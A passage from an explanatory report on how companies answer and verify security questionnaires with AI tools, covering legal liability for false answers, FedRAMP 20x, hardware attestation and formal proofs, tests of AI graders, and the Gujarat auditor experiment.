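A senior official at the contractor must also affirm every year that the company still complies. Between assessments, the government again relies on a signed statement, and a false one can lead to a case under the False Claims Act.

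### When an insurer finds the false answer

Companies also fill out questionnaires when they apply for cyber insurance, and a false answer can put their coverage at risk. In July 2022, the insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to void a policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The manufacturer had stated that it protected its systems with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. After a ransomware attack, Travelers investigated and alleged that the manufacturer had used it to protect only its firewall.

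Travelers asked for rescission, which treats a policy as if it had never existed. The manufacturer agreed within about two months, so it lost its cover for the attack, and the court never decided whether the answer was false or how much it mattered.

The rules vary by state, but in Illinois an insurer can rescind coverage over an innocent mistake in an application if the true answer would have materially affected its decision to accept the risk. So if an answering tool reports a written policy as actual practice, the company could lose its insurance even if its staff acted in good faith.

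Insurers have their own conflict of interest. Checking every applicant is expensive, but after a large claim an insurer has a reason to compare the application with the facts. A false yes can therefore go unnoticed for years while the company pays its premiums, then be discovered when the company needs a payout. So an insurance form is probably the one a company should be most reluctant to let a model complete without review.

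### A false yes that nobody read

Suppose Larkfield sells software to a federal agency under a contract that requires yearly penetration tests, and Larkfield's head of security signs a form the answering tool completed. The False Claims Act makes no exception for text that software wrote. Liability depends mainly on what the signer, or others at the company, knew.

In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that this depends on what a defendant actually thought and believed. Reckless disregard includes being aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that a claim is false and submitting it anyway. Applied to row 87, the ruling suggests different results depending on what happened before the signature:

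| What the signer did | Likely view under the Act |
|---|---|
| Knew that no test had taken place | Actual knowledge |
| Suspected it and avoided asking | Deliberate ignorance |
| Approved all 200 answers unread, knowing that the tool makes mistakes | A good argument for reckless disregard |
| Read the policy, asked the responsible team and had no reason to doubt the reply | Probably an honest mistake |

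The third row matters most for automated answering. A signer who knows that even 95% accuracy means about ten wrong answers on a 200-question form could not easily claim to be unaware of the risk. The government would still have to show that the false answer was material to its decision to pay, and many of the ten errors would be too minor for that.

Two decisions from other settings suggest that courts will hold people and companies responsible for what their AI tools produce. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had signed it without reading the decisions. The judge said that using AI was not improper in itself, but that lawyers must check the accuracy of what they file. The lawyers had also made their position worse by standing by the fake decisions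 after others questioned them.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The decision does not bind a court that hears a dispute over a questionnaire, but a vendor that blames its answering tool would face much the same objection.

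If Larkfield's buyer is an ordinary company with no federal contract at stake, it has to rely on contract law or sue for misrepresentation. A contract claim is simpler if the contract includes the answer as a promise, because the buyer doesn't need to prove what anyone at Larkfield knew. Without such a promise, Larkfield may point to a clause that excludes earlier statements. Software contracts also often cap the vendor's liability, for example at a year's fees, which could be far less than the cost of a breach.

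A buyer that sues for fraud normally has to show that it relied on the false statement. This could be hard if only a grading model read row 87. The buyer could argue that it relied on the answer through its software, much as it would through an employee. But if buyers distrust questionnaires as widely as Sridhar claims, vendors will argue that nobody could reasonably have relied on one.

The buyer may also have to answer to regulators. European data-protection law requires a company to use only suppliers that offer sufficient guarantees about how they will protect personal data. Summer Fowler, another adviser at IANS, warned after the Delve allegations that companies with invalid attestations could face fines of up to 4% of global revenue under that law, and possibly criminal liability under American health-privacy law. A "met" from a grading model would show that the buyer had a process,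 but a regulator could still ask whether it was reasonable to rely on a model.

The toolmaker is harder to hold responsible because it can say that it supplied a draft and the customer approved it, as Delve did about its templates. An approval button gives a person a chance to correct the answer, but it also gives the toolmaker evidence that the customer accepted it. The toolmaker's defence is weaker if it advertised that its answers needed no review, or knew that its product regularly turned written policies into claims about what a company actually does.

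Vendors can reduce their exposure without writing every answer by hand. IANS recommends picking five to ten controls at random and confirming that the evidence behind the published answers exists and is current. If Larkfield has 200 controls and picks ten, it has only a 5% chance of including the penetration test, so the person signing should also check the answers that matter most to the buyer.

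## Checking the system instead of the text

Someone who checks ten controls still has to decide what counts as evidence for each. For example, a buyer has several ways to check multi-factor login, the control at issue in the Travelers insurance case.

Suppose 60 accounts at Larkfield can open customers' payroll data, and 57 of them use multi-factor login. When a buyer asks whether all such accounts use it, Larkfield answers "Yes." Two of the other three accounts belong to contractors whom an administrator exempted last spring because they had trouble with their phones. The third is on an old database with its own password, which Larkfield never connected to its central login service.

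### Five kinds of evidence for one control

From weakest to strongest, the buyer could get:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What the buyer would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in a policy | Somebody at Larkfield wrote the rule down | All three accounts |
| A screenshot of the settings page | The general setting was on when somebody took the picture | All three accounts, because the exemptions are on another page |
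| An export of the configuration | The login service's full rules and exemptions on one date | The database, and any change since that date |
| A live query by the buyer | The same rules at this moment, in a file that Larkfield can't edit | The database |
| A test login with only a password | Whether the control really stops someone | Every account the tester doesn't try |

Larkfield supplies the first three itself, so they have the same limit as its other documents. The query and the test login give the buyer information that doesn't go through Larkfield.

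A test login shows whether the settings work, and it is the best evidence about the accounts it covers. But it can't replace the query, which covers every account in the login service's records. A tester who tries one account at random will find it protected 57 times out of 60, and a special account Larkfield creates for the tester will certainly be protected. To find the database, somebody has to compare the login service's records with a list from elsewhere, such as the cloud provider's bill.

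The wording of the question also matters. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators*, part of the rules for the US program that vets cloud services for federal agencies, call for passwordless login where feasible, and otherwise for strong passwords with a second factor that resists phishing. Codes sent by text message don't meet that standard, because a fake login page can capture them. Larkfield's buyer asked only about "multi-factor login", so 57 accounts with texted codes would all count as having it.

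### Continuous monitoring and machine-readable records

The result of a live query may be out of date a day later, so continuous control monitoring repeats the query on a schedule. A program retrieves the accounts from the login service every hour or every day, checks each one against the rule, records the result with a timestamp, and alerts the security team when an account fails. It would have flagged the two contractors within a day, while a yearly audit might not have found them until winter.

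Staff and buyers usually see the results as green or red on a dashboard. In its guidance, FedRAMP warns assessors not to rely on a green status alone, because it can hide missing accounts, an incomplete inventory or a faulty connection. Larkfield's dashboard wouldn't show the database. FedRAMP therefore asks assessors to examine both the control and the system that measures it: which accounts the system covers, where its data come from, what code produces the result and what counts as a failure.

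A red result can be a good sign, since it may mean the check has found a real weakness. If buyers reject every vendor with a red result, vendors will have a reason to loosen their checks. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025) quotes guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, that monitoring is meant for responding to risks, not just displaying them. A buyer could learn more by asking how long failures usually last than by counting them.

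Buyers also need the results in a format that software can read. NIST publishes one called the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL). A vendor that uses it writes its security plan as structured data instead of a Word document, which Precision Federal, a company that writes about federal compliance, describes as 1,000 pages long. Each control has an identifier and separate fields for details such as who is responsible for it and how the vendor implements it. An ordinary program can then list the controls that have changed since last month, without a language model to interpret the prose.

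OSCAL standardizes the format of a record but can't ensure that its contents are true. Larkfield could paste its sentence about yearly penetration tests into the description field and mark the control as implemented, and the file would still be valid OSCAL.

### FedRAMP 20x

The US government is now trying to certify cloud services using this kind of evidence. Under FedRAMP's older process, a company describes its controls in a security plan that is often 800 or 1,000 pages long, and an outside assessor checks the controls once a year. FedRAMP launched a replacement, called 20x, in March 2025.

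A company in 20x must demonstrate a set of outcomes, called Key Security Indicators, and can choose how to measure each one. The first pilot had seven groups of indicators with 51 specific checks, according to Teuscher, who led several submissions to it. FedRAMP wanted software to validate at least 80% of the requirements. The company submits a machine-readable file instead of the long narrative, and much of the evidence comes directly from its systems. An assessor examines both the security and the measurements. FedRAMP then decides on certification, and each agency decides whether the product is safe enough for its own use.

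FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that 26 companies submitted complete packages to the Phase 1 pilot in 2025. By the time the pilot ended, FedRAMP had reviewed only 13 of them and granted 12 pilot authorizations. The submissions' quality ranged from extremely high to "terribly confusing", and FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, said too many were "not good enough."

MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported the remark when Waterman restricted entry to the second pilot. Makers of compliance software were the largest group of applicants, so the results may not generalize well to ordinary vendors. FedRAMP also concluded that the method improved overall security, but the recap doesn't include any measurement of this.

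The second pilot, from November 2025 to March 2026, received 14 qualifying submissions and tested the method at a higher security level. FedRAMP then opened 20x to all cloud companies. Its new rules become mandatory on January 1, 2027, and it will stop taking new applications under the older process on June 11, 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026).

*FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported on November 3 that the AI company Perplexity had received the first full certification at Class C, roughly the old "moderate" level. Seven products had the new entry-level certification, and nearly 100 more were in the process. Other products, including ChatGPT, still held certifications from the pilots.

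Coalfire, a firm that assesses cloud companies, objected early on in *FedRAMP 20X and the Automation of Arrested Development*. It argued that automation shifts costs to companies, which must build and maintain the evidence software, and requires "trust in telemetry over reality". Coalfire would prefer that hired attackers test live systems at random. They could well find Larkfield's forgotten database, which a query would miss. But a failed attack shows only that one team didn't get in with the time it had, so it makes sense to use both queries and attacks.

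Coalfire also complained that the draft indicators were too ambiguous for a clear pass or fail. Coalfire has a commercial stake in how assessments work, but FedRAMP's experience supports this complaint. The login indicator still contains the words "when feasible", and FedRAMP acknowledged after the second pilot that assessors were unsure how deeply to test.

Vendors also hire and pay their own assessors, a problem that predates 20x. Dudley and Burke (2026) describe it in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit.”*, an investigation of a Microsoft product called GCC High. A former FedRAMP reviewer told them that two assessment firms, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately admitted that they couldn't get enough information from Microsoft. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and Coalfire didn't respond to questions. Former employees also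 told ProPublica that FedRAMP, which has lost much of its staff, is now little more than a rubber stamp. The agency that runs it says that oversight has become stronger. Automation could help a small staff review more products, but somebody still has to read the code behind the passing results.

### Signatures and hardware attestation

Even good evidence can change between the system and the buyer. A digital signature protects against this. Suppose a testing firm sends Larkfield a report, which Larkfield forwards to the buyer:

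1. The firm's software computes a hash of the report, the same kind of fingerprint that can reveal a changed model file.
2. The software signs the hash with a private key that only the firm has.
3. The buyer computes the hash of the file it received and checks the signature with the firm's public key.

The check fails if Larkfield has changed one "failed" to "passed". If the check succeeds, the buyer knows that someone with the firm's key signed exactly this file, but not whether the firm tested anything. In DeepDelver's account of the Delve case, the auditor's digital signature was the only difference between the pre-written drafts and the final reports.

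Hardware attestation does something similar for running software. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the computer's operator can't read. *EnclaveX* (2026) and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describe the main steps:

1. When the protected environment starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads.
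2. The chip signs a report containing the hash, with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The report can also include a random number from the verifier, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
3. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, which shows that the report came from a genuine chip.
4. The verifier compares the hash with that of the software it expected.

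The verifier learns that a genuine chip loaded exactly this program. If Larkfield ran its monitoring software this way, a buyer could tell that nobody had rewritten it to report only passing results. But Larkfield could still connect the unaltered program to a test copy of its login service, where every account is in order.

The same technique could make grading more accountable. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies it to public grants. A registry that grades questionnaires could prove to a vendor which model and prompt it used. The vendor would then know that the registry had followed its announced procedure, but not whether the grade was right.

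### A safety test that outsiders can verify

Hardware attestation could also help with questions about AI safety, where a developer doesn't want to hand its model to an auditor. The auditor doesn't want to show the developer the test questions either, because the developer could train the model on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that runs the tests without either party having to share its material with the other.

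The developer and the auditor first verify the protected environment, then send it the encrypted model and the encrypted test. The environment runs the test and releases only an overall score. The hardware signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, and the statement goes into a public log. When a customer later uses the model, a second protected environment loads it only if its hash matches the one in the log. Each reply can include signed proof that it came from the model with that score.

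Tying each score to a hash of the model would solve the problem of models that change after review, because a changed model has a different hash and the old score wouldn't apply to it. It would also prevent honest mistakes, such as mixing up the results of two versions.

Schnabl and colleagues tested a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They ran it in Amazon's protected environment, which uses ordinary processors, and compared this with running it on a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs AI models.

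| | Protected environment | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper gives the extra cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure is for an ordinary, unprotected processor. Protection multiplies the cost by a further 2.2, for a total of about 48 times. A small audit is still cheap. If Larkfield's 1,000 trick questions each needed a reply of 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the replies would cost about $17 instead of 36 cents and take 45 hours instead of 25 minutes. Schnabl and colleagues expect that protected GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

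The model had to be compressed to fit into the protected environment. The design lets a developer use an audit of the compressed model as an approximation for the full one, since the hardware can prove that the compressed model was made from the full model. But this doesn't prove the two behave alike. The full model scored 7.5 points higher on the knowledge questions, though part of that gap came from differences in the test setup.

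Hardware has improved since. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still described protection as limited to a single GPU. The August paper on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips describes a system that protects several GPUs and the connections between them. This matters because the largest models don't fit on one GPU.

Few buyers can use any of this yet. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) found that none of the four AI vendors it surveyed offered NVIDIA's protected mode through their APIs. The grant-evaluation paper describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in protected hardware and publishes which model and system prompt it has approved. The paper also says Anthropic has published a technical approach, although *Beyond Training* found no documented service from the company.

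Users must also trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack protected environments. For Larkfield, a more ordinary problem is that the score covers only the model. Whether the payslip chatbot reveals a colleague's salary depends largely on Larkfield's instructions and on the records the chatbot can open. The auditor would have to test the model with both, and Larkfield would need a new test whenever either changed.

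### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof can establish how a program will behave before anyone runs it. The proof is a series of logical steps that a small program can check one by one. If the check succeeds, it doesn't matter whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof, or how carefully.

Such proofs used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude, working with the verification company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines. No buyer could read that much, but buyers don't need to, because a computer can check it all. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

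The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding programs huge numbers of varied inputs. A proof covers every input within its stated limits, not only those tested. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs by Claude that 239 test programs, about two per library, exit normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

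Suppose Larkfield uses one of these libraries to read the spreadsheets that customers upload. The proof doesn't cover Larkfield's own code or the parts of the library that the test programs never call. It also doesn't apply directly to the version on Larkfield's servers if those servers use another type of processor, as most do. And a library that reads a salary of $4,100 as $1,400 could still satisfy the proven property, because it wouldn't crash.

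A buyer therefore has to read the property carefully, but can leave the proof to the checker. This is much better than an AI-written paragraph about secure coding, which the buyer would have to trust. But few questions on the form are precise enough to have provable answers.

### What technical checks miss and what they cost

A technical check can correctly confirm that a program ran but miss that it failed to do its job. Suppose Larkfield's backup program records "backup completed" in a signed log every night, but an engineer has moved the payroll data and the program now copies an empty folder. The log is genuine and unaltered, so someone would have to restore a backup and look inside to find the problem. The evidence check in the 200-question example caught 80% of the false yeses, but a check that relied on logs like this one would catch fewer.

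People can also stage what an assessor sees. Dudley and Burke describe the indictment of a former employee of the consulting firm Accenture, accused of telling others to hide the "true state of the system" during demonstrations to assessors. She has pleaded not guilty. An assessor who chooses what to inspect, without warning, is harder to mislead than one who watches a prepared demonstration.

Automated checks cannot answer some questions. Two of FedRAMP's indicators require a company to keep reviewing how effective its security training and its incident procedures are. Software can count the employees who finished a course, but it can't tell whether they would recognize a fraudulent email. Similarly, an AI questionnaire might ask whether the safety team can stop a product launch. A log of past launches may help, but if the team has never tried to stop one, somebody has to interview the people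 involved and judge their answers.

Better evidence also requires access, which vendors may refuse. FedRAMP spent 480 hours and 18 technical sessions on Microsoft's GCC High and still didn't get the diagrams it wanted showing where Microsoft encrypts data. Microsoft said there was no standard for such diagrams and that it had shared the information in other ways. FedRAMP eventually approved the product anyway, partly because several agencies already used it. An ordinary company buying payroll software has far less leverage over its vendor than the US government had over Microsoft.

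The workload can be hard on small vendors. Teuscher's pilot submission took one or two full-time engineers, even with AI tools and evidence from earlier audits. That could be a fifth of the staff at a ten-person start-up.

Vendors also have good reasons for secrecy. If 100 buyers can query Larkfield's login service, attackers can reach it through 100 more organizations, and a list of accounts without multi-factor login would show them which accounts to try first. Larkfield could instead offer a query that returns only how many accounts can open payroll data and how many of those have multi-factor login. A buyer who saw "59" and "57" would know that the "Yes" was false without learning any names, although the count would still omit the old database.

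## Testing the answerers, the graders and the auditors

A vendor that won't let buyers query its systems may still agree to prove a few of its answers. If the buyer picks those answers at random after the vendor submits the form, a small number of checks can reveal a lot about the other answers.

### How many answers to check

Suppose a share *f* of the vendor's yeses is false, and the buyer checks *n* of them against real evidence. The chance of finding at least one false yes is about

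$$P = 1-(1-f)^n$$

If 10% of the yes answers are false, checking five of them has a 41% chance of finding a false one, and checking twenty has an 88% chance. In the 200-question example, where 17.6% of the yes answers were false, checking five would find a false one 62% of the time.

These figures assume that a check always detects a false yes. If it detects only 80% of the false yeses examined, twenty checks succeed 81% of the time instead of 88%. Even after twenty correct answers in a row, 14% of the yeses on the form could still be false, by the same calculation that gave the chatbot's possible leak rate.

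Random checks work well against a vendor that is careless throughout, but they will probably miss a single false answer such as Larkfield's, so the buyer should also check the few answers that matter most to them. When an answer fails a check, the buyer should find out why. If a false yes came from an outdated policy, other answers based on that policy are probably wrong too.

### When lying stops paying

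Random checks can also influence vendors that the buyer never gets around to checking. Let *B* be what a vendor gains from a lie that nobody detects, *L* what it loses if the buyer catches it, and *p* the chance of detection. The expected gain from lying is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*, which is negative when

$$p > \frac{B}{B+L}$$

Suppose the lie would win the vendor a contract worth $100,000 in profit if undetected, and cost it $400,000 in penalties and lost customers if exposed. On average, lying would lose the vendor money once the chance of detection exceeded 20%. A buyer could reach 20% by checking 40 of the 200 answers on every form, chosen at random, or by checking every answer from a randomly chosen fifth of vendors. Both take the same number of checks.

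The formula also shows that mild consequences weaken the checks. If exposure costs the vendor only $25,000, the chance of detection has to exceed 80%. If the buyer just asks for a corrected answer, the vendor loses nothing by trying.

This reasoning applies to vendors that know they are lying. Larkfield's staff may believe the answer in row 87. The threat of a penalty can't deter an honest mistake, but it can give them a reason to look for the test report before they send the form.

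### Planting false answers

A buyer that relies on a grading model can measure how many false answers the model misses:

1. The buyer collects forms for which it knows the truth. Its own company is the easiest subject, because it can inspect its own systems.
2. It makes some of the answers false and leaves the others true.
3. It runs the grader with the usual rubric, prompt and attachments.
4. It records the share of false answers that the grader passed and the share of true answers that it flagged.

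The buyer needs to know both how often the grader misses false answers and how often it flags true ones, since a grader that flags everything never misses a false answer. Suppose a grader flags 40 of 50 planted false answers and 5 of 50 true ones. On a form with 170 yeses, 30 of them false, it would flag about 24 false answers and 14 true ones, so most flags would be worth following up. On a more honest vendor's form with only 2 false yeses, it would flag about 2 false answers and 17 true ones, and the reviewers might soon start ignoring the flags. With only 50 false answers in the test, the grader's real detection rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%.

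The same method works for tools that review scientific papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and others by deleting it, and ran the papers through general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. These are some of the results:

| System | Planted errors caught | Comments made |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
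| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 |
| Refine.ink (commercial) | 57 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial) | 30 | 125 |

Systems that made more comments generally caught more errors. Litvak did not measure how many of the other comments were wrong, so the ranking could partly reward systems for commenting on everything. The models also caught nearly all of Litvak's first set of errors, which were too easy. A buyer that plants only obvious contradictions could likewise overestimate how well a system catches errors.

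Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged that there might be others. Missing information matters at least as much in a questionnaire, where a vendor can leave out an exception or the date of a test. The planted answers should therefore include omissions. They should also include some false answers with a matching false policy. A text-only grader will probably pass nearly all of those, and the buyer will then know how much it has to check by other means.

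Vendors can test an answering tool in much the same way. They can give it a set of documents with known gaps, such as a policy that requires a penetration test but no test report. They then count how often the tool writes a false yes and how often it leaves a blank when the documents contain the answer.

A test result applies only to the version tested. Litvak notes that developers can update the models behind several of the names in the study without changing those names, and that the commercial tools show no version number. Newer versions aren't always better. Claude Opus 4.8 caught fewer errors than Opus 4.6, although the difference is small enough to be chance. Buyers should repeat the test after every known update, and on a schedule in case they miss one.

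They should also test the finished product instead of relying on scores for the model inside it. The organizers of AAAI-26, an AI conference, built a benchmark of planted errors to test their multi-step review system. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), the system caught significantly more errors than the same kind of model did alone.

### A grader from another developer

Litvak's results are more encouraging about adding a second grader than the research on shared errors was. Together, the general-purpose models caught 91 of the 100 errors, 20 more than the best single system. The findings may differ because the tasks do. A model searching a long paper can overlook an error that another model notices, but two models judging the same sentence about penetration tests are more likely to make the same mistake for the same reason.

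The second grader should be the one that catches the most errors the first one misses, which isn't necessarily the one with the next-best score. Refine.ink caught fewer errors than several cheaper systems, but it added more to the best model's results than any of them did. It cost about $8.77 per error caught, compared with about four cents for the leading models. To compare candidates, a buyer can run each one on the buyer's own planted answers and count the errors it catches that the first grader missed.

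Adding graders also adds false alarms. The eleven systems in Litvak's main results made 3,641 comments on ten papers, including duplicates, and someone would have to sort through them. Several models are also not equivalent to a panel of people, because they tend to raise the same issues more often than people do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. The issues raised by two AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers.

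A grader from another developer may catch more misreadings and reduce self-preference, but it can't make up for evidence the vendor never supplied.

### How well people catch AI errors

Most buyers and vendors leave the final approval to a person. The best experiments on how well such reviewers perform come from medicine, and some of the results are alarming.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists were shown suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

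| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists, who could see the images themselves, were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The study used a simulated AI that was wrong unusually often, so the study's percentages don't carry over to other settings. Reviewers who see errors less often might be even less alert.

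The pattern also appears in real clinics. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, where a model commented on clinicians' notes. Physicians later reviewed 1,469 records and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them. Clinicians let 67 such recommendations into the final record. They also left their notes unchanged in 62% of cases, even though the model's advice almost always followed local guidelines. But in 118 cases, the tool fully removed a risk that was in the clinician's original notes.

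General cardiologists did better in the randomized trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. They found clinically significant inventions in 6.5% of a model's responses and usually recognized them, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall when they used the model. They had the patient's test results, so they could check the model's statements against the evidence.

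Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments from many fields. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that people with AI did better than people alone in 85% of these studies, but on average did slightly worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding a human reviewer to a good AI grader could therefore make its decisions worse if the reviewer overrules it when it is right.

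The closest recent study to questionnaire review is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. Before a court grants one, someone has to check that the filings meet a list of requirements, such as proof that the debtor agreed to the debt. In the study, an AI assistant suggested answers and cited the passages that supported them. Across 204 comparisons, reviewers with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate for each case and spent over 25% less time on each requirement. They raised fewer false alarms, and there was no sign that they missed more real problems.

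The citations probably helped because the reviewers had to judge what the filings contained and could read the cited passage in seconds. A citation to Larkfield's policy would help a reviewer confirm only that the answer is faithful to the policy.

People also defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. It adds that the AI's explanations don't reliably help and can increase trust in wrong advice. Explicit warnings about errors look more promising. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which participants classified invented tissue samples with help from a biased AI, and those who had been warned picked up less of its bias. Training may help too. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a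 small simulation with radiology residents, in which those with more training were much less likely to be misled.

### What a deadline does to review

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a simple model of how checking time affects results. Suppose a reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find an error that is there. The chance of finding it within *V* minutes is then

$$s(V) = 1-e^{-V/\kappa}$$

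If κ is five minutes, as in Lijo's example, a reviewer finds 63% of errors when spending five minutes on each answer and 18% when spending one minute. A reviewer with one hour for all 200 answers has 18 seconds for each and would find about 6%. The true figure is probably lower, because 18 seconds is barely enough time to open the right document.

The reviewer could instead spend the hour on twelve answers, at five minutes each. If the twelve are chosen at random, the reviewer will find only about 4% of the form's errors, fewer than by skimming. If the twelve include a quarter of the form's errors, the reviewer will find about 16% of the total. A grading model can help by directing the reviewer to the answers most likely to be wrong, if the buyer has tested how accurate its flags are.

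Lijo also calculates when checking stops being worthwhile. If each answer takes five minutes to check, and an error takes ten minutes to fix but ten hours to deal with if it gets through, reviewers should keep checking until fewer than about 0.85% of answers are wrong. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, they would need to check 352 answers in a row without finding an error. A vendor that wants to send answers without review could use this as a minimum test, with its own time estimates in place of Lijo's.

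An AI reviewer can check less and miss more errors when it is told that errors are rare. In an experiment by Lijo, a model had to check nine figures in each AI-written brief against company filings. When the prompt gave an error rate ten times lower than the real one, the model checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate. The experiment used one model and no people, but buyers should still be wary of telling a grader that a vendor's answers come from a "verified" library.

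### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on how to keep outside auditors honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, as a software company does for a SOC 2 report. The rules looked strict, since auditors needed technical qualifications, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

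Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's largest cities, and randomly chose about half for the new rules. The other plants kept the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor, and the plant had to use it.
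- **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a common pool. Plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 on average, which was often less than an honest audit cost.
- **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, at the same spot and usually within a couple of weeks, without warning.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

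Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants under the old rules, where auditors weren't expecting it. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. In the back-checks, 59% did. Auditors had reported 73% of their readings as just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, but only 19% of the back-check readings were in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

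Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules changed who paid them and who might check their work. Better auditors joining the new system can't explain that difference.

The plants also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the researchers' own network, J-PAL, gives as a 28% cut in emissions. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the regulator's penalties. Honest reports changed what plants did mainly where a bad report had consequences, and the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of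 cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit.

The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The trial also lasted only two years, and the back-checkers might eventually start colluding with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but they call these numbers tentative.

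In 2015, Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state, with a fixed fee and software that picks the auditor. India's national audit rules of 2025 also provide for random selection, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can hire auditors themselves, and that the rules don't address the conflict of interest that comes from paying them.

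### What software buyers could copy

The deterrence formula helps explain why the package worked. Random assignment and fixed pay removed most of what an auditor could gain by pleasing a plant, the back-checks raised the chance of detection, and the bonus made inaccurate readings costly. Each part has a possible equivalent for SOC 2 reports or a registry's outside audits:

| Gujarat | Equivalent for software vendors | Main difficulty |
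|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A registry or insurer picks the auditor from a qualified list | It needs the power to make vendors accept the choice |
| Central payment | Vendors pay a fixed fee into a pool | Audits differ greatly in size |
| Back-checks | Another firm repeats a random sample of the tests | Some past events leave few traces |
| Pay for accuracy | Auditors earn more when repeated tests match theirs | Many controls require judgment |

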